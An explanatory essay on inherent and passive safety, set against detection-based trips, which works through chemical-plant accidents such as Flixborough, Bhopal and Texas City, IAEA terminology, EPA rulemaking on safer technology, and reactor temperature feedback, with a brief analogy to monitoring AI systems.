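# Inherent and passive safety as an alternative to detecting unforeseen states

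## Two ways to keep a dangerous system safe

Inherent safety removes a hazard from an industrial plant through the choice of materials and design. Passive safety leaves the hazard in place and controls it with gravity, heat flow, strong walls or other physical effects, without outside power or signals. Active safety systems need power, signals or human action, and usually have to detect a dangerous condition before they respond to it. Chemical engineers have promoted inherent safety under that name since the late 1970s, and designers of nuclear reactors rely on all three kinds of protection. Developers of artificial intelligence can similarly monitor an AI system for dangerous behaviour or restrict its knowledge, goals and access.

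The choice matters because protective equipment that relies on detection responds only to conditions its designers thought to measure. If the system enters a state they did not foresee, the equipment may do nothing.

### One tank, protected twice

Suppose a factory keeps a liquid at 80 °C in a tank. Steam at 200 °C flows through a jacket around the tank, and a control valve lets in just enough of it. Above 150 °C the liquid decomposes and gives off gas fast enough to burst the tank. If the control valve sticks open, the temperature of the liquid, T, climbs towards the temperature of the heating medium, T_h, at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

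dT/dt = (T_h − T) / τ

Here τ is a time constant that increases with the mass of liquid and decreases with the heated surface area. The liquid takes τ × ln[(T_h − T₁) / (T_h − T₂)] to go from T₁ to T₂. If τ is one hour, the liquid takes about 17 minutes to go from 80 °C to 110 °C and another 35 minutes to reach 150 °C.

The usual protection is a trip, an automatic shutdown that starts when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. In a nuclear reactor, this is called a scram. A thermometer in the tank and a second valve in the steam line are enough. The valve closes when the reading passes 110 °C, with about half an hour to spare.

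If the steam is replaced with hot water in a jacket open to the air, the water boils at about 100 °C and gets no hotter, however much heat goes into it. With T_h at 100, the equation gives a heating rate of zero once the batch reaches 100 °C, so the heater cannot bring it near 150 °C. This holds even if a valve sticks, the thermometer breaks or the operator is absent. However, water heats the batch more slowly. Warming it from 20 °C to 80 °C takes about 83 minutes with water and 24 with steam, assuming that heat crosses the wall equally well in both cases.

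People have faced the same choice since prehistory, according to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Those who settle near a river can build on high ground, or build low and manage the floods with dikes and walls.

### The parts of a trip

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, gives standard names to the parts of a trip in its 2022 glossary. The "protection system" is everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act, the "safety system settings" are the limits, and the "safety actuation system" is the equipment that carries out the action. The logic between sensor and actuator turns readings into a decision. Every part of the trip depends on someone having anticipated the dangerous state.

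The IAEA describes a safety task as starting with the sensing of variables that indicate "a specific postulated initiating event", which by definition is one that designers identified in advance. They then have to choose a measurable quantity to stand for the event, and that quantity does not always track it. The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?*, a collection of plant accidents by the British safety engineer Trevor Kletz, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply that a plant needed for firefighting. The designers used pressure to indicate whether water was available. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the line kept the reading up, and the alarm did not sound.

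The error can be far larger. On 23 March 2005, during a restart at BP's Texas City refinery, operators overfilled a tower that separates hydrocarbons. According to Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, the liquid reached 30 metres, fifteen times its normal level, while the level transmitter showed a safe 2.64 metres and falling. A trip that took its signal from that transmitter would not have activated. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

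The limit itself depends on assumptions. In the tank, 110 °C is a sensible setting because someone measured the decomposition temperature as 150 °C. If a contaminant lowers that temperature to 105 °C, the tank can burst even if every part of the trip works. A limit also assumes that danger builds up gradually in the measured quantity. The IAEA uses the term "cliff edge effect" for the opposite case, in which a small deviation abruptly puts a plant into severely abnormal conditions.

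The logic often requires coincidence, meaning that two or more channels must signal at the same time before the system responds. This prevents one faulty thermometer from shutting down the plant. But suppose the tank has three thermometers, the logic requires two high readings, and a hot spot forms beside only one thermometer. The system then treats a correct warning as a fault, because its designers expected real overheating to show up throughout the tank.

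Finally, the actuator performs one action, which somebody chose as the safe one. Closing the steam valve stops the temperature rising if steam is the cause, but not if the heat comes from a reaction within the liquid. Sometimes the action itself does harm. The chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives the example of early car air bags, which used sensors and logic to detect a collision and a bag to protect the occupants. They seriously injured or killed some small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. The actuator also needs supplies, such as compressed air or electricity, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts as part of the safety system in its guidance *Control systems*.

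The evidence on how often foresight fails, compared with hardware, is old and thin. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers 34 control-system incidents, in an analysis that dates from 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes as inadequate specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). Inadequate specification, the largest group, is not quite the same as failure to anticipate a state, since a careless specification can omit a danger that any competent engineer knows about, and HSE itself thought that obvious defects lay behind the incidents. The count also leaves out every case in which a safety trip worked.

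The usual measure of a trip's quality does not capture this kind of failure. For a trip that has to act no more than about once a year, engineers quote a probability of failure on demand. If the steam valve sticks open once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in a hundred, that fault overheats the tank once in a thousand years. A fuller sum would be

F = f_d × p + f_u

where F is the total frequency of accidents, f_d the frequency of faults for which the designers planned a response, p the probability that the trip fails when one occurs, and f_u the frequency of accidents from states that the trip does not cover. A second valve or better thermometers bring down p. They may leave f_u exactly where it was.

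### Hazard, risk and the kinds of protection

By the late 1980s, reactor designers were using "inherent" and "passive" widely, mostly without defining them and sometimes in conflicting senses. After a 1988 meeting in Västerås, Sweden, consultants drafted a common vocabulary in two rounds, which the IAEA published as *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), usually cited as TECDOC-626. The drafters' "sanity test" was that no definition could allow anyone to call the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plants inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

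Inherent safety draws on the work of Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed their large stocks of flammable and toxic material, as Hendershot recounts in the engineering magazine CEP (2012). Chemical engineers now practise his approach as inherently safer design, under four headings: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

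In both industries, a hazard is something that can cause harm. Chemical engineers define it as a physical or chemical characteristic, such as the toxicity of chlorine, that they cannot remove without changing the material, the quantity or the operating conditions. The IAEA's 1991 report uses the word without a definition, but the later glossary defines it as the potential for harm, or a factor that might work against safety.

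Risk also takes likelihood into account. The IAEA writes it in the glossary as a set of triplets, {S_i, p_i, X_i}, each made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of its consequence. A common shorthand multiplies probability by consequence and adds up the results, R = Σ p_i C_i, where C_i is the consequence measure for scenario i. Both start from a list of scenarios, so a state that nobody has described is left out. But a hazard can be found in the material itself before anyone has worked out how an accident might unfold.

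*Inherent safety* is safety from a specified hazard, achieved by eliminating that hazard through the choice of material and design concept. The IAEA applies the term strictly: no change of any kind, from inside or outside the plant, may lead to an unsafe condition. Its example is a plant with no combustible materials, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else happens in an accident. The tank with the water jacket does not meet this standard. Its heater can no longer make the liquid decompose, but a fire next to the tank still could. The tank would need a different liquid to meet the definition. Chemical engineers would call the water jacket inherently *safer*, and only with respect to a named hazard.

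*Passive safety* applies where the hazard remains. A passive system works without external power, signals or forces, and relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy stored within it. The IAEA classes all other systems as *active*. The drafters considered a simpler criterion, "no moving parts", but preferred to classify systems by principle of operation because the simpler criterion would have needed a list of exceptions for devices such as rupture discs, which burst at a certain pressure.

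A component is *fail-safe* only with respect to a specified failure, and only if that failure leads directly to a safe condition, without bringing a backup system into action. Suppose compressed air holds the tank's second steam valve open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve, so the valve is fail-safe for loss of air but not for a jammed stem.

The *grace period* is how long a safety function holds after an incident without any action by staff. According to the IAEA's glossary, it typically ranges from 20 minutes to 12 hours. Automatic equipment, passive systems or the heat capacity of a structure can provide it. To calculate the grace period of a nuclear plant, engineers must first define which accidents to consider and how much radiation to allow outside the plant, so the result depends on those choices.

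### Four degrees of passivity

An appendix to the IAEA's 1991 report lists three physical requirements for a safety action, which moves a system from its normal state to its safe state. The system needs "intelligence", meaning a signal or a change in some quantity that starts the action. It also needs power or a motive force to make the change, and the means to keep working in the new state. In the steam-heated tank, the thermometer and its logic provide the intelligence, compressed air or a spring moves the valve, and the closed valve has to stay closed. A system is passive when it meets all three needs from within itself.

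Real equipment does so to varying degrees, and the consultants sorted it into four categories.

| Category | What moves | What starts the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Nothing has to start it | The metal cladding that seals in nuclear fuel |
| B | Fluid only | Heat and pressure conditions in the plant | Natural circulation, a flow driven by the difference in density between hot and cold fluid, through a heat exchanger in a pool |
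| C | Mechanical parts, with or without fluid | Forces from the process itself | A tank of emergency coolant that discharges through a check valve when reactor pressure falls |
| D | Whatever the passive process involves | An external signal | Control rods that drop under gravity on a signal from trip logic |

The consultants called Category D "passive execution/active initiation" and attached three conditions. The energy must come from a store such as a battery or a raised tank of water, the valves that start the process must be single-action, and nobody may start it by hand. A system that meets these conditions needs neither mains electricity nor an alert operator, but it still depends on detection. The example in the table is a scram, in which the rods fall only after a sensor, a limit and logic have triggered their release. Its designers can fail to foresee a fault in the same ways as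 the designers of any other trip. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "passive shutdown" whether a reactor's shutdown depends on someone having predicted the fault.

Category C also requires some foresight. A spring-loaded relief valve needs no outside signal, but an engineer chose the spring that sets its opening pressure. The valve responds to pressure whatever the cause, so the engineer has to know how much pressure the vessel can take and how fast the gas must escape, but doesn't have to guess why the pressure rose.

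The chemical industry uses "passive" more narrowly. Hendershot reserves the word for devices that control a hazard without sensing elements or moving parts, which would exclude categories C and D. His example is a reaction that can generate 120 pounds per square inch in the worst runaway, inside a vessel built for 200. This design doesn't require anyone to detect the runaway, but it does depend on a correct estimate of the maximum pressure. In CEP he concedes that people may disagree about whether such a vessel is passive or inherent, and thinks the label hardly matters if the design is sound. Under the IAEA's definitions the vessel is plainly passive, since the pressure still occurs and the wall can, in principle, break.

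The IAEA's 2023 *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* calls the 1991 report the most common reference for classifying passive equipment, and defines a grace period in essentially the same way. Its description of a passive system is looser, because it allows the system to start "automatically or manually", whereas category D rules out a manual start. By that wording, a system can count as passive even if a person must first recognise the emergency. Its definition of a passive component, quoted from the glossary, is stricter than the 1991 wording. The component must not depend on external input "such as actuation, mechanical movement or supply of power", which brings back some of the "no moving parts" idea that the 1991 report had set aside.

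### Two cautions

One of the IAEA's two warnings about these terms is against calling a whole power reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. An inherently safe plant would have to eliminate all its inherent hazards: the radioactive products of fission and their decay heat, which continues after the chain reaction stops; the excess reactivity that could let power surge; and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. The IAEA thought this impossible for reactors of a practical size. A design can be inherently safe against one of these hazards and still be exposed to the others. The 2023 report repeats the advice and also rejects "walk away safe", a label for plants that need no operator action for an indefinite time, because it could suggest that staff would leave during an accident.

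The other warning is that passivity is not the same as reliability. Passive equipment avoids some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing, but not others, such as structural failure and deliberate interference. A feature in a lower category may be the better choice for a given job, and active equipment with variable controls can do some jobs much more precisely, which operators may need during an accident. The consultants were even more doubtful about treating passivity as proof of "assured adequacy", meaning that a feature will do enough when it is needed. Operators can turn up a pump that delivers too little water, but the flow from natural circulation depends on the temperatures and heights in the circuit, and it may be too low even when no part has broken.

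## Removing hazards from chemical plants

If a plant no longer contains a hazard, nobody has to ask whether a pump, a valve or a natural flow will control it. Chemical engineers began to study ways of removing hazards systematically after an explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in June 1974. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and held a large amount of it hot and under pressure. A bypass pipe failed, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud of vapour that exploded.

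Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, blame the disaster mainly on the poor engineering of the bypass. They add that it would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its normal boiling point or had its control room further away. None of these changes required anyone to predict that this particular pipe would break.

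The plant held so much liquid because its chemistry was inefficient. Only 6% of the hydrocarbon reacted on each pass, and the plant had to recover the other 94% and send it round again, as Purdum, in *Fast Facts Podcast*, recounts from a 2009 article by Kletz. Suppose a plant has to convert a mass P of raw material every hour, the liquid spends t hours in the reactors, and a fraction x of it reacts on each pass. The reactors then hold a mass

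M = P × t / x

With x at 0.06, the reactors hold nearly 17 times as much liquid as they would if everything reacted in one pass in the same time. At 50% conversion, they would hold about an eighth as much as they do now. Chemists cannot simply raise x, because the products oxidise more readily than cyclohexane does, and a longer reaction makes more waste. But the formula does show that conversion is worth improving. Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the unreacted material gets a series of "free rides", which makes low-conversion processes inefficient as well as hazardous.

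Kletz turned this into a general principle in his 1977 lecture, which *Chemistry and Industry* published in May 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". By his own later account, the idea had not occurred to the official inquiry or to most commentators. Kletz asked why there was so much liquid behind the broken pipe, rather than why the pipe broke, a question that leads investigators to recommend better pipes.

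In the passage that Hendershot quotes in CEP, Kletz complained that designers had usually given the size of the stock "no conscious thought" and had accepted whatever the process called for. He did not propose a ban on large stocks. He accepted that alternative processes would take time and might often prove impossible, and he trusted good design and operation to keep large stocks under control.

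### Minimise

Bhopal is the standard example of why a plant should hold less hazardous material. In December 1984, highly toxic methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in another, and storing it was convenient but not essential. Kletz argued that if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been "a few kilograms" from a broken pipe instead of "a hundred tons" from a tank. These are round figures, but they differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

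A leak is limited to a few kilograms only if it is stopped quickly. Kletz cites a calculation that a pipe with a 5-centimetre bore can in theory carry 20,000 tonnes of material a year, or about 38 kilograms a minute. If such a pipe broke and the flow continued at its normal rate, a few kilograms would escape in several seconds and more than two tonnes in an hour. Someone or something still has to notice the break and close a valve. For 1,000 tonnes a year, a 1-centimetre pipe is enough, and it would leak just under 2 kilograms a minute. A process that consumes the intermediate as it is made therefore still needs detection, but it makes an accident smaller and slower, and far less material can escape if detection fails.

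Kletz thought that reactors offered more scope for removing hazards than any other equipment, since many reactions are slow and need a large vessel. Better mixing can raise the conversion. If the liquid still needs a long time to react, a long thin tube can replace a pot. The tube's cross-section limits the rate of a leak, and an operator can stop the leak by closing one valve.

Dow Chemical overhauled a phosgene plant in Portugal that it had acquired along with a European urethanes business. The plant made phosgene, a toxic gas, from carbon monoxide and chlorine, then used it to make an ingredient of polyurethane. Dow had little experience of phosgene. Its engineers scored the plant on an index that combines toxicity, volatility, quantity and the severity of the process. It scored 60% higher than any other Dow operation in Europe. According to a training course by Sandia National Laboratories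 (2012), one large risk was a pipeline that held 7,500 kilograms of liquid chlorine at 8 bar. The engineers switched it to chlorine gas, which is much less dense, and cut the amount in the pipe by 90%. Across the plant, the largest single inventory fell from 50 tonnes to 1.

Leaks became much smaller and rarer, maintenance costs fell, and the investment returned 46%. The account comes from a Dow engineer, and companies are more likely to present projects that went well. Still, it shows that removing a hazard can pay for itself.

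After Bhopal, many companies drastically cut their stocks of methyl isocyanate and similar intermediates, but some still stored them. On 28 August 2008 a runaway reaction burst a 17-cubic-metre vessel at an insecticide plant in West Virginia, killing two people and injuring eight. A nearby tank of methyl isocyanate survived. Its owners had identified a nearby explosion and fire as a risk, and had installed water cannons to keep the contents cool and a shield against debris. Murphy and Ackroyd count this as a success for inherent safety, but it seems more like a success for foresight, because the toxic stock was still there and the defences matched a danger the owners had already identified.

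### Substitute

Many water treatment plants disinfect with chlorine, which arrives as a liquefied gas in pressurised containers. If a container leaks, a toxic cloud can drift into the neighbourhood. Sodium hypochlorite, or bleach, also disinfects, but it is dissolved in water, so a spill mostly stays on the ground. Plants need a greater weight of bleach than of chlorine. If an eighth of the bleach's weight is usable chlorine, a plant that used 100 kilograms of chlorine a day needs 800 kilograms of bleach. It also has to keep the bleach away from acids, which make it give off chlorine gas.

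The substance to replace can be as ordinary as water. At Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, workers were blending a mixture known to be unstable in contact with water, a job that should have taken less than an hour. But the equipment used water for cooling and on the blender's mechanical seal. Staff found water in the blender several times during startup but carried on because they wrongly believed that a nitrogen atmosphere made the operation safe. On 21 April 1995, operators noticed heat and gas and asked for technical advice. After a delay, the mixture exploded and five employees died, even though staff had detected the warning signs. Murphy and Ackroyd suggest using an inert oil on the seal instead of water, which would have removed one way for water to enter the blender, regardless of how staff interpreted those signs.

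Kletz gives an example in which substitution removes the danger from a state that an operator might easily miss. One way to purify helium is to pass it over carbon at −196 °C, the temperature of boiling liquid nitrogen. The carbon takes up impurities, usually with no trouble. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, however, the carbon takes up oxygen preferentially, and carbon soaked in oxygen can explode. An engineer could add an oxygen analyser and a trip, but only if someone had thought of the possibility. Silica gel is less efficient than carbon but cannot burn, so using it instead prevents this explosion even if nobody analyses the gas.

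A substitute can also have a built-in limit, as the water jacket on the tank did. Treatment plants sometimes add sulphuric acid to drinking water to control its acidity, and a faulty dosing pump can add too much. Carbon dioxide also controls acidity, but the excess does not dissolve, so the pump cannot overdose the water.

Substituting a safer chemical spares the designer from listing every way a known hazard might escape, but it doesn't remove a hazard that nobody has noticed. Manufacturers long used a solvent called dimethylformamide to speed up a common reaction that makes acid chlorides. Chemists then found that it reacted with another ingredient to form a potent carcinogen. Replacing dimethylformamide with triethylamine removed the carcinogen, but only after someone had discovered it.

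### Moderate

Moderation keeps the hazardous material but holds it in a less dangerous form. Ammonia is a good example because the benefit is easy to calculate. It boils at −33 °C, so a plant can store it as a liquid either under pressure at ordinary temperatures or refrigerated at about atmospheric pressure. If a pressurised tank leaks, the liquid is suddenly far above its boiling point, and some of it turns to vapour at once, taking the heat it needs from the rest. The fraction is roughly

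f = c × (T − T_b) / L

where T is the storage temperature, T_b the boiling point, c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of liquid by one degree, and L the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram. For ammonia c is about 4.7 kilojoules and L about 1,370. At 25 °C, f comes to 0.2, so a fifth of the escaping liquid flashes into gas, and the violence of the boiling throws much of the remainder into the air as spray. At −33 °C, f is zero. The spill forms a pool that evaporates only as fast as the ground and air can warm it.

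The same effect made Flixborough so destructive. Kletz noted that many oxidation plants held large amounts of flammable liquid under pressure above its normal boiling point, and that leaks turned to vapour and spray.

Unlike substitution, refrigeration is a partly active protection, because it relies on a machine that has to keep running. If the machine stops, heat leaking into the tank boils off ammonia, which operators must then recover, burn or vent. They usually have time to do so.

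Diluting a hazardous material can make it safer without relying on a machine. Alfred Nobel's dynamite of 1867 was nitroglycerine absorbed in an inert carrier, which made it safer to handle, as Richard Santo and three fellow consultants point out in CEP (2023). Mines mix rock dust into coal dust for a similar reason. Plants can buy materials as pellets instead of powders, which leaves less dust to explode. A chemist can also run a reaction in a solvent that boils below the temperature at which a runaway would begin. If the mixture overheats, the boiling solvent carries heat away and holds the mixture at its boiling point until the solvent runs out. These measures may not lower the total energy, as Sandia National Laboratories caution about moderation in general, but they reduce the damage it is likely to do if control fails.

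Distance works in much the same way, and some engineers count it as moderation. Kletz extended his slogan to say that people who are not there cannot be hurt. A shanty town had grown up close to the Bhopal plant. At Texas City, temporary buildings for maintenance workers stood near the tower that overflowed, which is one reason the explosion killed so many. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, where 167 people died in July 1988, the living quarters sat on top of the production equipment. Purdum suggests that most of those who died would have lived if the quarters had stood on a separate platform connected by a bridge.

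### Simplify

Simplification removes parts and steps that can go wrong. One plant found that maintenance staff had reinstalled important relief valves backwards after testing them, because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that each valve fitted only one way round. At another kind of plant, an operator might have to climb up and down stairs three times during startup to operate valves in the right order. Putting the valves together reduces this to one climb and gives the operator fewer chances to get the order wrong. The consultants in CEP use both examples, and Kletz describes a case like the second, in which two valves were on different floors and needed two workers, who could misunderstand each other.

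The effect of fewer steps is easy to estimate. If an operator makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and mistakes are independent, a procedure of n steps goes wrong with probability

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of at least one mistake is about 3% for 30 steps and about 1% for 10. Treating mistakes as independent is optimistic, since a tired or badly trained operator is likely to make several together, but removing a step always removes the chance of getting that step wrong.

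Kletz's translucent plastic tank is an even simpler case. A plant can use one for liquids that do not burn, and operators can see the level through the wall, so they do not have to trust a transmitter as the operators at Texas City did. Nobody could have built the Texas City tower out of plastic. This limit is typical of simplification, whose best examples are often in the easier parts of a plant.

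Simplification is the weakest of the four inherent safety strategies against unforeseen states. Sandia National Laboratories does not consider it "first-order" inherent safety, because the hazard is still there. For example, a valve that fits only one way rules out a known mistake but doesn't reduce the amount of toxic gas in the pipe.

### Where the hazard goes

Critics object that keeping a smaller stock may mean more handling. Suppose a factory uses 12 tonnes of a toxic gas a year. Workers make 12 connections a year with one-tonne cylinders, or 120 with 100-kilogram cylinders. If one connection in 10,000 goes wrong and empties the cylinder, an accident happens about once in 830 years with the large cylinders and about once in 83 years with the small ones. The average loss of gas is 1.2 kilograms a year in both cases, because accidents with the small cylinders are ten times as frequent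 but a tenth of the size.

Which is better therefore depends on how close people are to the release. If 100 kilograms disperses before it reaches the houses and a tonne does not, the neighbours are much safer with small cylinders. The worker who connects the cylinders is not much safer, because even a small release may kill someone at arm's length. The best solution is to avoid the connections too, by making the substance on demand or bringing it in through a pipeline. However, a factory with no storage tank has to stop when its supplier does, and it has less protection against a batch of poor quality.

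Substitutes bring hazards of their own. A low-boiling solvent that limits a runaway reaction also gives off more flammable vapour. A pump without a seal avoids seal leaks, but it may overheat quickly if it runs dry, so it may need extra protection. At Dow's plant in Portugal, water was getting into the process and causing corrosion, so engineers replaced the water in the heat exchangers with other fluids, including Freon 114 for cooling. Freon 114 is a chlorofluorocarbon that damages the ozone layer, and governments have since phased it out.

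Stronger equipment can also make an accident worse. On 19 December 2007, workers at T2 Laboratories in Florida were making a petrol additive in a vessel that normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch when the reaction got out of control and set off a second, unwanted one. The pressure rose at about 2,200 bar a minute. The vessel could hold 600 pounds per square inch, and its safety disc was set to burst at 400. By the time the disc opened, nothing could stop the reaction, and the vessel exploded with the energy of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people. Murphy and Ackroyd argue that the vessel would have released far less energy if it had relieved its pressure, or even broken, sooner. The company did not understand how much heat its chemicals could produce, so it could neither remove the hazard nor choose the right disc.

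A process is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard, so engineers are usually, and rightly, advised to compare the old hazards with the new. But this comparison brings back some of the dependence on foresight that inherent safety was supposed to reduce. Engineers can learn from decades of accidents with the old process, while the replacement may have had none, perhaps only because few people have run it.

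A third difficulty is that the risk may move to other people. Manufacturers make bleach from chlorine, so a town that switches from chlorine to bleach may cause a factory elsewhere to handle more chlorine. A company can also pay a contractor to carry out its most dangerous step, which improves the company's record without removing the hazard, and may move it somewhere worse. Santo and his colleagues say bleach may still be the better choice, depending on how each site receives its chlorine and whether the total risk falls. One factory with trained staff, few neighbours and a pipeline may well be a better place for chlorine than water works in fifty towns, but someone has to check, and the people near the factory may reasonably disagree.

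Sometimes the hazard is the product itself. Petrol is useful because it burns, and Hendershot finds it hard to imagine a way of making it that eliminates flammability. A refinery can still keep less of it in process, use simpler equipment and change the other chemicals it uses. For example, many refineries make a component of petrol in alkylation units that use hydrogen fluoride as a catalyst. This acid is lethal at 30 parts per million, but it is not part of the final product, and refineries have run similar units with sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts. Modifying or replacing a unit to avoid the risk of a toxic hydrogen fluoride cloud costs $50 million to $900 million.

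### Why companies have moved slowly

Companies have needed persuading to build safer plants, even though these are often cheaper. Kletz studied why by looking at Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation and similar jobs that holds much less liquid than a conventional column. Higee worked and could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but very few were in use, even in the company that invented it. Managers distrusted rotating machinery, although Higee ran no faster than an ordinary centrifuge. Distillation equipment was also a small part of a project's cost, so a project manager stood to gain a little if Higee worked and to lose a great deal if it delayed the plant. Kletz wanted large companies to buy one or two units centrally and absorb the risk, but many had given control to separate business divisions and had nobody who could do this.

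The problem gets worse once a plant is built. Designers can change the chemistry cheaply while they are still planning the process, but the owner of an existing plant has already paid for the old process and can add another alarm instead of changing it.

### What regulators require

Regulators already use the amount of a hazardous substance a plant holds to decide whether to regulate it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies its Risk Management Program to any plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in a process. For hydrogen fluoride, the threshold is 1,000 pounds, or about 450 kilograms. Owners of these plants must analyse a worst-case release, report past accidents, and run programmes for prevention and emergency response.

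A threshold gives owners a reason to minimise their stock of a hazardous chemical, because a plant that gets below it escapes these duties. This incentive exists only near the threshold. A refinery that cuts its hydrogen fluoride from 100,000 pounds to 50,000 makes its worst possible accident much smaller but still has the same legal duties. The number of registered plants fell from 12,396 in 2014 to 11,510 in 2023, but the drop could reflect closures as well as safer processes.

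Making companies look for safer processes has proved much harder. When the EPA wrote the programme's main rule in 1996, some commenters asked it to require such a search. It refused, saying that plants' safety teams already regularly suggested smaller stocks and safer materials without regulation. New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, later required reviews for some hazardous processes. The EPA added a national requirement in 2017, removed it in 2019 before most of the 2017 rule had taken effect, and restored and extended it in 2024.

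The 2024 rule covers the more hazardous processes in the chemical industry and the petroleum and coal products industry. Every plant with such a process must evaluate safer technologies and alternatives as part of its regular hazard analysis. Some plants must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable and implement at least one safeguard. This can be an inherently safer change, a passive measure such as a dike or blast wall, or a combination of alarms, controls and procedures that gives at least as much protection. These stricter duties apply to plants within a mile of another regulated plant in the two industries, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. Plants must comply by 10 May 2027.

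On 24 February 2026 the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to withdraw most of this. Under its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), existing plants would no longer have to evaluate, assess or implement safer technology. Only new processes would need an evaluation, but this would apply in every industry. The EPA would use enforcement to demand safer technology from individual plants with poor records. Because it would act only after an accident or inspection had identified a plant, this approach is weak against a rare disaster at a plant with a clean record.

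The agency's case rests mainly on cost. It estimates that the full set of duties would cost the plants under the stricter rules about $209 million a year. Between 2014 and 2023, accidents at those plants caused an average of $278 million a year in damage the agency could put a price on. The duties would therefore have to prevent at least 75% of that damage to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no data that suggest they would prevent even half.

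This is a serious argument, but it leaves out rare catastrophes, which matter most for inherent safety. The EPA acknowledges that its damage figures omit some harms. More important, average damage over ten years without a Bhopal is a poor guide to the value of preventing one. If a single release would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a given year, it adds $100 million a year to the expected damage, even though most decades would pass without one. Nobody knows the real probability, so the calculation does not prove that the rule is worth its cost, but it shows how much the answer depends on events that may be missing from the accident record.

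The EPA stresses that most of the accidents that affected people or property outside the site happened at plants exempt from the stricter duties. By its figures, the 662 plants that those duties cover had 91 of the 335 accidents, or 27%, but they are less than 6% of the 11,510 plants in the programme. Their accident rate per plant was about six times that of the rest. Part of the gap exists because a recent accident is one of the ways a plant comes under the stricter duties.

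The evidence on whether such reviews prevent accidents is weak. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with similar requirements were no lower than in the country overall. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion. The later judgement looks right. A state that would otherwise average one accident a year would have about ten in a decade, give or take three by chance, so a requirement that prevented three of them would be almost impossible to distinguish from luck.

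The EPA also raises the risk-shifting objection, and adds that owners who must install any option found practicable have a reason not to consider expensive ones, even the most effective. The EPA's opponents point to the continuing harm under the existing programme. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports more than 2,800 incidents at regulated plants since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. These figures cover all accidents, including those that no process change would have prevented.

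The 2024 rule was still law in the autumn of 2026, and Earthjustice still described the changes to it as a proposal on 24 September. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the public sent in about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May, and a final rule should follow in late 2026. Until the EPA issues a final rule, plants must meet the existing requirements, including the 2027 deadline. In its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), Sidley describes most of the lawsuits over earlier versions as pending but dormant, and expects the next version to be challenged in court too. A refinery owner deciding now whether to replace a hydrogen fluoride unit, a project that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, cannot tell whether the law will require even a study of the alternatives when the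 deadline arrives.

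## Reactors that lose power as they heat up

Designers have less scope to remove hazards from a nuclear reactor than from a chemical plant, because the dangerous fuel is what produces the power. But they can choose how the core behaves when it gets too hot. In many reactors, a rise in temperature slows the chain reaction, so power falls whatever caused the overheating and whether or not any instrument detects it. Engineers call this negative feedback, and have tested it in working reactors by firing a control rod out of one kind and switching off the cooling pumps of another.

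### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core or disappear into other materials, and the rest can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance:

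ρ = (k − 1) / k

In *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, 1,000 neutrons with a k of 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations. In a TRIGA, a common type of research reactor, a neutron lasts about 43 millionths of a second, so 50 generations would take about 2 milliseconds. At that rate, the power would multiply by about 10²⁰ in one second.

Operators can control a reactor only because some neutrons are released late. About 0.7% of all the neutrons, a share written β, come from the decay of fission fragments, after an average delay of roughly ten seconds. While the reactivity ρ is below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons. At a reactivity of 0.002, the power takes about 25 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, which leaves time to move a control rod. If ρ exceeds β, the reactor is "prompt critical" and its power can multiply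 within milliseconds. Engineers call a reactivity equal to β one dollar and divide it into 100 cents.

The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. Part of it comes from the fuel, which is mostly uranium-238. Uranium-238 captures more neutrons as it gets hotter, which is called the Doppler effect. Another part comes from the moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. In most water-cooled reactors, the moderator is the water. As the water warms, it expands and slows fewer neutrons, so reactivity falls.

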